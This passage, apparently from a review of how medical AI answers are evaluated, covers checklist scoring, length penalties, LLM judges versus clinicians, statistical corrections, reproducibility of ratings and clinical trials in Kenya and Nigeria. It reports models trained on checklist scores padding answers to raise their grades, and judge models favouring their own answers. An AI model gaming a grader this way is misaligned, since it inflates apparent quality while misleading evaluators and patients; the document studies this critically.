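An overall score also doesn't show where a model is weak. *InclusionMed* divided the tasks by the expertise they require and compared ten leading models. The median score was 69.1 for patient communication, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61.4 on communication and 21.0 on safety and ethics. An evaluator who needs dose calculations should look at the medical calculation score rather than the total.

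### Unforeseen errors and padding

As the example of the ear candle showed, an answer can meet every criterion and still give dangerous advice that nobody foresaw.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by reading some real answers before writing the checklist. OpenAI seems to do roughly this. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes checklists. An error that one reviewer finds can then become a checklist item for grading all later answers. However, new models may make new errors, so a physician should still read a random sample of answers without the checklist.

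Padding exploits the opposite weakness. A model that mentions everything remotely relevant will meet more criteria, and few checklists have a line that penalises the extra reading. HealthBench Professional therefore includes an adjustment for length, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer's score falls by about 0.029 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and rises by the same amount for every 1,000 below. If answer A had 800 characters and answer B had 5,000, A's score would rise from 0.65 to 0.69 and B's would fall from 0.70 to 0.61.

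Adjusting for answer length can change a study's conclusion. In *MeditronFO*, fine-tuning raised Apertus-70B's HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3, a gain of 9.9 points. It also made the answers 1,810 characters longer, and after the adjustment the gain was only 4.6 points.

The extra text may still have been useful. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested the effect of length directly by telling two models to be concise, to answer normally or to give detail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer was about 500 characters with the concise prompt and 1,900 with the detailed one. Scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters across the experiment, but asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the figure mixes the effects of useful content and padding. There is also no agreed penalty for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report*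 deducts nearly three times as much per character on HealthBench's hard questions as on HealthBench Professional.

Developers can also tune a system to the length-adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system made of several cooperating models, reports that the system's answers to the 525 tasks averaged 0.47 when they were shorter than 2,000 characters and 0.68 when they were 2,000 to 3,000. After the system was then told to aim for the second range, its average answer length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. But the instructions also told it to cut filler and keep doses and warning signs, which is what a length penalty should encourage.

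Padding gets much worse when developers train a model on checklist scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five judges, using the same checklists. Before training, the model's answers averaged 1,610 characters and scored 0.266 on a sample of HealthBench. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, they grew to 3,869 characters and scored 0.296. With gpt-oss-120b, 97% of answers reached the length limit and the score fell to 0.208, probably in part because the limit cut answers off.

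Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a length penalty to the training with GPT-4o mini. Answers then averaged 1,815 characters and scored 0.314, higher than the longer answers had scored without the penalty, so most of the added text had not raised the score. An evaluator can look for the same pattern by reporting the average length next to every checklist score.

### Checklists that a model writes

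Writing a checklist takes a physician about as long as rating several answers, so researchers have tried to automate it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, automated part of the work with a method called ORACLE. Physicians define in general terms what matters in an orthopaedic plan. ORACLE uses these definitions to turn each patient's reference answer into a scorecard of decisions, and measures how many of those decisions a new answer covers.

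Twelve orthopaedic specialists ranked models' answers to 691 cases, and ORACLE's scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.895 with their rankings (negative because the best answer has rank 1). This correlation is far stronger than word-matching metrics achieve, though a wide range of quality among the answers would strengthen any such correlation. Li and colleagues note that ORACLE captures what an answer explicitly contains, while physicians also consider priorities, context and risk. A scorecard taken from a reference answer also misses what the reference leaves out, so ORACLE could not have produced an eardrum warning from the ear-wax reference unless the physicians' general definitions called for one.

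*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* had a model do the whole task and compared the result with clinicians' work. The study concerns clinical notes, not answers to patients. Hyperscribe, the product it tested, updates the patient's record from the audio of consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote checklists for 823 excerpts from real and synthetic consultations. For each excerpt, two clinicians separately compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. Unlike HealthBench's, these criteria had no penalties, and the model that applied them could give partial credit.

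The study then tested whether each checklist reproduced its author's choice of best and worst notes. The model scored each of the two notes three times, and the checklist passed only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. This check is worth copying because it needs no expert time beyond reading a few answers. Only about half of the 5,797 checklists passed, which suggests that it is hard to turn a clinical preference into criteria a model can apply. Among those that passed, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100, partly because checklists with no gap had already been excluded.

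OpenAI's o3 wrote its own checklist for each excerpt at a cost of about 2 cents, against $29.50 for a clinician's. Spreading the clinicians' 919 hours over only the 1,646 checklists that the study used would give about $56 each. To compare the two kinds, the study ranked ten notes per excerpt with each checklist and calculated Kendall correlations between the rankings, for seven successive versions of Hyperscribe:

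| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' checklists | A clinician's and o3's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's checklists agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Much of this came from a fall in agreement between clinicians. The median score rose from about 84 to 95, and at least a quarter of the later notes got full marks, so there were fewer differences between notes to rank. The study argues that o3's checklists must also have improved, because they agreed slightly more with clinicians' checklists than before. But o3 apparently wrote only one checklist per excerpt, so its checklists stayed the same while the notes changed. A safer reading is that o3's checklists missed some serious faults in the early notes that clinicians' checklists caught, and that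 later notes had fewer such faults.

Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employs several of its authors. The paper proposes using cheap checklists for routine tests of new versions and keeping a share of clinicians' checklists to test the cheap ones against. That seems right, but the clinicians' checklists should go to the cases where an error would do the most harm.

### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

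Evaluators can also skip the checklist and have a model rate answers directly, as a physician would. Williams and colleagues tested this on the Rwandan answers, which six clinicians had already scored from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Five models scored the same answers on the same criteria, given four examples of human scores.

A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

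| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Compared with the clinicians | Odds of a higher score for each standard deviation of extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close overall | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | × 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | × 1.20 |

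The model judges were consistent but agreed only weakly with the clinicians. Repeated runs of the same judge had an average Kendall correlation of 0.85. Different judges correlated at 0.51 with each other, different clinicians at 0.37, and judges with clinicians at only 0.24. Measuring reliability alone would have made the judges look like better raters than the clinicians.

All the model judges failed on demographic bias. They gave nearly every answer full marks, although local clinicians found potential bias in some of the roughly 3,000 answers. Most judges also scored irrelevant content more leniently than clinicians did. This fits their tendency to score longer answers higher, which persisted even though the prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the score.

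The count of four out of 11 is hard to interpret because it is based on average scores. A judge could match the clinicians on a criterion and still rank individual answers differently. A judge that scores every answer half a point too low would fail the test but still rank systems perfectly. GPT-5's harshness matters less than Gemini's preference for long answers, because harshness lowers all systems' scores alike, while a preference for length raises the scores of the wordiest systems.

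Some of the disagreement between clinicians and model judges may also come from clinicians' errors. Clinicians showed the strongest preference for answers from their own group. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when a fellow clinician had written the answer, compared with 1.66 times when Gemini rated answers from Gemini models. Williams and colleagues point out that a model judge might differ from clinicians because it is closer to the truth, though local knowledge could just as well explain the clinicians' preference.

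Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. HealthBench's judge checked whether an answer contained something specific, such as a drug and its dose, while the Rwandan judges rated how well an answer fitted the local context on a five-point scale. The narrower task is plausibly easier, but the two studies also used different models, languages and definitions of a match, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of a checklist.

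Model judges were much cheaper than clinicians. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per evaluation. Williams and colleagues calculate that a clinician cost 75 times as much, though the ratio is only about 12 if the clinician's $9.17 fee covered all six responses to a question.

### Ten physicians and nine judges in Germany

Model judges did much better on short factual answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* introduces MedQADE, a set of 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered the questions. Physicians, who could see the card's own answer, marked each response as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions, so each physician could be compared with the consensus of the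 other nine.

The physicians averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 in this comparison. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine model judges, reached 0.69 against the consensus of all ten physicians. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.62, and the weakest judge, the small open model Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.33. Judges vary too much for an evaluator to trust or distrust them as a group, or to infer much about one from another's result.

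Judges could still be biased even when overall agreement was good. Five of the judges had also written the answers, and four of those five marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Physicians rated 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct and 56.6% of GPT-5 Nano's, a gap that a bias of this size could erase or reverse.

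A model judge's preference for its own answers can be explained by the errors it repeats when judging. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug treats a disease will write that answer, and will probably rate it correct when judging. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison, or by having models from at least two families judge every answer.

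The judges also rarely abstained from rating an answer. The median physician abstained on 13.7% of answers to the hardest questions, compared with 2.7% for the easiest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 answers. An evaluator who plans to send only difficult cases to a physician therefore can't rely on the judge to identify them.

### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges might cancel their biases if those biases differ, but the evidence for this is weak. In Rwanda, an equal-weight average of all five judges matched clinicians on one criterion, fewer than Claude or GPT-5 alone. Weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores raised this to five criteria, but Williams and colleagues fitted and tested the weights on the same criteria, which inflates the result. In MedQADE, the best possible panel had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. *LLM judges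 align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade-press report, describes a system in which several judges deliberated under a coordinator. The system cost more and took longer than the best single judge, but agreed with clinicians no better.

The most favourable study is *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases from South African public hospitals. They then scored 330 diagnoses by models and ward doctors, from 1 to 5, for the diagnosis, the alternatives considered, the reasoning and the risk to the patient. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, each given the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the standard.

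The judges were stricter than the specialists and gave exactly the same score only 20% to 32% of the time, but they ranked the diagnoses similarly. The panel's ranking of eight sources of diagnoses had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the specialists'. Unlike in MedQADE, no judge clearly favoured models from its own company. Giving the judges the specialists' diagnosis may have helped, since they then had less need to rely on their own incorrect medical knowledge.

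Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which an evaluator scored a diagnosis at least three points safer than the specialists did, when the specialists considered it dangerous. The panel of model judges made this error in 4.2% of dangerous cases, and a second group of human experts made it in 16.7%. The second group scored only 30 diagnoses, so its figure is based on at most two diagnoses and hardly shows that the judges are safer than physicians.

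The judges' errors also overlapped. Of the eight severe errors made by at least one judge, five were made by most of the panel. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel makes, and disagreement between judges won't reveal it. In one case, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis dangerous because the patient was young, but the judges hadn't been given the patient's age. A fourth judge with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. The specialists also made an error when they marked one diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included.

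A panel of judges can help find errors in the references. Rouillard and colleagues had the judges compare models' diagnoses with the ward doctors' original diagnoses. The lower the models' safety scores in this comparison, the more likely specialists were to reject the ward doctors' diagnosis. A low score from every judge can therefore mean that the reference is wrong, so such cases are worth a physician's time.

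### Correcting a judge with a few expert ratings

A biased judge can still save expert time if the evaluator measures the bias. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression to convert each judge's scores into expected expert scores. This method can stretch the scale unevenly but never reverses the order of two scores. After fitting it to the 330 diagnoses that specialists had scored, they could apply it to about 3,000 others. The judges' systematic strictness largely disappeared, and the correlation between the panel's and the specialists' rankings rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. But the conversion may not hold for newer models that make different errors, and by itself it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the corrected average.

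Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction for averages, and it includes the uncertainty. A judge scores a large number of answers, physicians rate a random sample, and the estimate is

mean model score + mean of (expert score − model score) in the sample

If the judge's scores average 4.1, but physicians in the sample score answers 0.3 points lower than the judge on average, the estimate is 3.8. If the judge scores every answer half a point too high, correcting for the average difference removes that error. Random disagreement between the judge and the physicians makes the average difference, and therefore the estimate, less certain.

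Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers, and both the judge and a physician score another 200. If expert and model scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the gap between them is 2 − 2ρ, and

standard error = √(1/2,000 + (2 − 2ρ)/200)

With the 200 expert ratings alone, the standard error would be √(1/200), or 0.071. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to 0.050 if their correlation with the expert ratings is 0.8, but increases it to 0.081 if the correlation is 0.4. The judge reduces the error only when the correlation is above 0.55. (If the 200 answers are among the 2,000, the two standard errors are 0.048 and 0.077.) The large judges in MORQA had average correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 with experts on single answers, well below 0.55.

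The evaluator can prevent the loss by multiplying every model score by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms of the estimate. Here the best weight is the correlation ρ divided by 1.1, which is 0.73 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.36 when ρ is 0.4.

| Correlation with experts | Standard error, experts only | Judge at full weight | Judge at best weight | Expert ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
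|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 478 |
| 0.4 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.065 | 234 |

The last column shows how many ratings the judge replaces. At a correlation of 0.8, it replaces 278 ratings, which would cost about $460 at the $1.66 per rating that Bologna and colleagues paid. At 0.4, it replaces 34, which would cost about $56. Scoring 2,200 answers at Claude's price in the Rwandan study would cost about $260. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore cost more than the ratings it replaces, unless the evaluator uses a much cheaper model or the physicians charge much more.

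The physicians' sample has to be random. If they rate only the answers that look suspicious, the gap between their ratings and the judge's won't represent the remaining answers. Each system being compared also needs its own sample, because a judge may favour models from its own family or the system with the longest answers. A single correction for all systems would leave that bias in place. At 200 expert ratings per system, comparing ten systems takes 2,000 ratings and costs about $3,300.

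Rare harm needs to be assessed separately because a small physician-checked sample can miss it. If physicians check 200 answers and find no severe error that the judge missed, the correction and its apparent standard error are both zero. By the rule of three, the judge could still be missing severe errors in up to 1.5% of answers, no matter how many it has scored.

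## Judging a finished evaluation

Most readers of a published evaluation can't rerun it, so they have to judge it from the paper. It helps to ask three questions in order: whether the paper reports how the experts rated the answers, whether other experts would get similar results, and whether the scores predict anything that matters to patients. The order matters because nobody can repeat a study whose instructions are missing, and scores that change with every new panel are unlikely to predict patients' health.

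### What papers leave out

Two audits from June 2026 counted how often researchers describe their human ratings. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences on computer-written summaries, conversations and other free text. They looked for 20 details in each paper, such as the number of raters and their instructions, and counted even vague mentions. Not every detail applies to every study, so they expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

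*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract similar details from 1,603 papers describing 2,667 separate rating or labelling tasks. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model matched the agreed human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%).

| Detail | Papers reporting it (Mei and colleagues) | Tasks reporting it (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) |
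|---|---|---|
| Qualities rated | 98% | – |
| Number of items rated | 85% | 86% |
| Number of raters | 77% | – |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% | 34% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% | – |
| Raters' training | – | 19% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% | – |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% | – |

The figures for instructions differ partly because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted only guidelines that the researchers had released. They also found that papers evaluating models reported less than papers creating datasets. Reporting was already improving before the main conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards, so a completed checklist does little to guarantee good reporting.

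The typical study in Mei and colleagues' audit had three raters and 170 rated items. Suppose those items were questions that two systems both answered, each acceptably about 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points. It would often miss a smaller one, so a finding of "no significant difference" in such a paper is weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

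Reported numbers can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues offer a description of their study as a template for other researchers. In it, they report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but in their methods section they report 81% and 0.51. The difference hardly affects their conclusions, but it shows why readers should compare the numbers in different parts of a paper.

Medical studies have similar gaps. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published between 2023 and July 2025. Adding up their counts gives these panel sizes:

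| Raters in the panel | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22 |
| 3 to 5 | 25 |
| 6 or more | 21 |
| Not clearly described | 3 |

In 51 of the studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Twenty-four studies used five-point Likert scales, the most common scale, and another 23 used scoring schemes the researchers had devised themselves. Only two relied solely on a validated instrument. Five studies didn't define the qualities they rated. Others used the same word for different things; "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity.

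The choice of qualities to rate is more worrying than the choice of scale. Forty-five studies rated factual correctness, but only 12 rated the potential for harm, and only one rated whether answers gave appropriate warnings. In most of these studies, an answer about ear wax could have omitted the eardrum warning and still scored well, unless the raters marked it down as incomplete.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a missing detail doesn't prove the researchers skipped a step. But some omissions matter more than others. Readers lose little if a paper doesn't report the raters' pay. If it doesn't say how many people rated each answer, readers can't work out the margin of error. Without the rating instructions, they can't tell what a score of 4 means.

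### Measuring how closely a repeat matches

A full description lets others repeat an evaluation, which is the only way to show whether its result holds. ReproNLP, a series of joint projects on repeating published evaluations, has done this for human ratings of computer-written text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. Each laboratory recruited new raters to judge the original systems' outputs for one quality, such as readability. The original researchers described their methods in detail, and laboratories repeating the same experiment were not allowed to discuss it with each other.

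To say how well a result repeats, researchers need a measure of closeness. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, recommends different measures for four kinds of result:

| Result | Measure |
|---|---|
| One score, such as a system's average rating | CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples |
| Scores for several systems | Correlations |
| Labels attached to texts | Agreement statistics such as kappa |
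| Which of two systems is better | P, the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order |

CV* expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s / c) / mean

Here n is the number of experiments, including the original, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and c is a correction for small sample size (0.80 when n is 2). If a scale doesn't start at 0, the analyst first shifts the scores so that the scale starts at 0.

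In one experiment, raters scored the readability of computer-written questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 originally and 3.85 in the repeat. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, which have a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 0.80 and then by 3.28 gives 0.232, and multiplying that by 1.125 and by 100 gives a CV* of 26. With only two experiments, readers can get almost the same result by dividing the difference between the two scores by the mean of 3.28 (0.86 / 3.28 = 26%).

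Belz and colleagues consider a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. When errors are rare, the label can depend on whether panels report the share of answers with errors or the share without. If one panel finds severe errors in 2% of answers and another in 4%, CV* is 67. If they report the same results as 98% and 96% of answers without severe errors, CV* is 2. For rare errors, the raw counts are more informative.

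### Which ratings repeated

The 2025 results ranged from almost identical to contradictory. The table gives the average CV* for each experiment.

| What the raters judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary is | 7, 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | unknown, 120, 120 | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
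| Readability of questions and answers | 5, 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6, 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of a summary | 4, 4, 4 | 34 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition has errors | 2, 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, the second panel gave stricter scores than the first but ranked the three systems in the same order. Its scores would mislead someone judging whether a system was good enough, but not someone choosing between the three.

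The experiment on scientific definitions is the closest to rating medical correctness, and its result was the least reproducible. Two raters checked 300 definitions from each of three systems and could look things up online. In the original experiment, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of the third's. In the repeat, which used two different raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The system that had clearly been the best came last, despite the hundreds of definitions rated per system.

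Belz and colleagues also gave the definitions to language models, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, supporting the original order. The researchers caution that the repeat's two raters may have been unusual, so this doesn't mean the repeat was careless. Physicians might agree better than these raters did, but readers of a paper with two raters can't tell whether either was unusual.

Of 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, 14 had panels of at least seven people, and CV* was below 23 in all but one of those 14. Results were also somewhat more reproducible when raters chose between outputs (average CV* of 16) than when they scored each output separately (23). Part of this advantage is built into the method. In the experiment on informative summaries, raters picked the best and worst of four, so each point one system gained was a point another lost, and a lenient panel couldn't raise every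 system's score.

One of the 26 experiments used medical text. Raters ranked simplified versions of clinical letters by how easy they were to understand, and the result repeated well, with a CV* of 6. But the panels had 98 and 40 members, and the task required no clinical judgment, so this result is weak evidence that safety ratings from three physicians would repeat as well.

### Ratings and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

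A perfectly repeatable rating may still measure something that makes no difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that collected both expert ratings and patient outcomes at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the consultation and display a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

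The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm. Family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the result was more common, or the rating higher, with the assistant.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
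| Rating of the note's completeness | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Rating of the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The experts clearly preferred the notes written with the assistant, but the trial didn't find a significant difference in treatment failure, antibiotic use or satisfaction. The odds ratio for treatment failure favoured the assistant, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). The odds ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in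 the assisted group, the raw rates would make the assistant look worse than it was.

The trial doesn't rule out an effect of the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The outcome also depended partly on expert opinion, because physicians decided which reported events counted as failures, and the definition included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions.

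### Reading the record and seeing the patient

Experts who rate notes can judge only what the writer recorded, so a note can seem consistent and well argued even if the writer missed a symptom. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, criticise retrospective reviews for this reason and compare one with the judgment of physicians who had examined the same patients.

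At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently. The physician then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians who had never met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them, working from the records. The table shows how the model's feedback changed the ratings for these 59.

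| Effect of the feedback | Academic physicians | Physicians who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Revised plan less harmful, minus original plan less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All four effects were significant for the academic physicians and none were for the physicians at the clinics, but the difference between the groups is less certain than that suggests. For plans with any error, the two groups' effects differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of roughly 6.5 if we treat their ratings as independent. The difference in the last row is clearer, and the effects on long-term harm are almost the same in both groups.

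Missing information in the health workers' notes can't fully explain the contrast either, because the academic physicians also saw the clinic physician's note and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of it to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra care the model recommended than the clinic physicians did. They may have judged the future risks better because of their longer training. But the clinic physicians had met the patients and may have had good reasons to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

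Laboratory tests give less subjective evidence. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. Yet they reported that the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The study can't show whether patients would have recovered better, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

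Someone rating an answer to a patient's question usually has even less information than the academic physicians in Kano. The rater of the ear-wax answers has only a few lines from the patient and cannot examine the eardrum.

### When ratings improve but outcomes don't

If experts prefer a system's answers but patients do no better, the ratings may be measuring the wrong thing. In Kenya, the officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so a more complete note may have reflected the model's writing more than any change in the patient's care.

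But valid ratings could produce the same pattern. About 98% of the Kenyan patients had no treatment failure, so even much better advice could have helped only a few of them. Good advice can also get high ratings and have no effect on patients if officers don't follow it. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the assistant's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% and not at all in 23%.

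A more direct test of the ratings is whether patients with highly rated notes do better than similar patients with poorly rated ones. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed consultations, so other researchers could check. They would have only about 42 failures to work with if the rate was the same as in the whole trial. If 15 of those were among the 1,000 patients with the better-rated notes and 27 among the rest, the difference would be important but just short of statistical significance. The analyst would also have to account for how ill the patients were, since complicated cases may lead to both worse notes and worse outcomes.

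Larger trials would help, but simulations based on the Kenyan results suggest that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Most evaluations of medical answers will never have outcome data on that scale. Evaluators can still check ratings against more direct evidence about the patient, such as a laboratory result or the judgment of a physician who has examined them.

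### General models and clinical AI tools

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study, shows how the three questions work in practice. It compared general-purpose models with AI tools built for clinicians. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, using Google's AI search summaries as a reference point.

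The comparison of general models with medical AI tools had three stages: 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, 500 HealthBench items and 100 questions that physicians had asked during their work. In the last stage, 12 US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, they rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models did better than the medical tools in all three stages.

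The procedure is easier to check than in most of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed. The panel was large, the raters were blinded, and the journal published the reviewers' comments. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* counts 1,800 clinician ratings, which works out to three for each of the six systems' answers to 100 questions. But Spichak (2026) reports in a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that the researchers released their scoring guide and only a sample of the physicians' questions. UpToDate called the sample limited and "non-reproducible". The second criticism is fair because outsiders can't put the same 100 questions to a new panel, though they could apply the scoring guide to their own questions.

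Readers can also estimate how precise the results are. With 100 answers rated three times each, the design matches the example in the section on dividing raters' time, where the standard error was 0.033. If these clinicians' verdicts varied as much as those in HealthBench, each system's share of acceptable answers would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The difference between two systems would have a margin of about nine points, or somewhat less if the analysis paired their answers to the same questions. A hundred questions are too few to rule out rare dangerous answers from any of the systems.

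The multiple-choice results show why the size of each difference matters. TechTarget reports these scores:

| System | MedQA score | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 487 |
| GPT | 94.2% | 471 |
| Claude | 90.2% | 451 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 448 |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 442 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions, which could easily be chance. Gemini's lead over both clinical tools is far too large to be chance. The claim that "general models outperformed clinical tools" correctly describes the ranking, but this test strongly supports it only for Gemini and GPT.

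The clinicians' ratings may not be repeatable, because another study from the same month had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, and preferred OpenEvidence's. The questions included 620 that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench.

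iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* points out that the two studies took their questions from users of different products. The 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* paper came from physicians using a general-purpose model at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. In each study, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions won. This may be because people learn what a tool is good at and probably stop asking it questions it answers badly. iatroX sells its own clinical AI tool, but readers can check where the questions came from in the two papers.

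The opposite results don't show that either panel was unreliable, because the questions, raters, rating method and some of the models differed. Feng and colleagues also tested a newer version of Claude, Opus 4.8. A small exchange could separate some of these explanations. Each research team would take 100 of its questions, collect fresh answers from OpenEvidence and one general model, and have both panels rate every answer once. The questions would explain the conflict if the winner changed with the question set, and the raters would if it changed with the panel. The 800 ratings would take about 53 hours and cost about $1,300 at the pace and pay of Bologna and colleagues' physicians.

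On the third question, neither study measured what happened to patients. The physicians' questions were real, but the clinicians rated the text of the answers, and nobody recorded whether an answer changed a prescription or whether the change helped the patient. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version of the *Nature Medicine* paper argued that the study had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, though the reviewer accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests.

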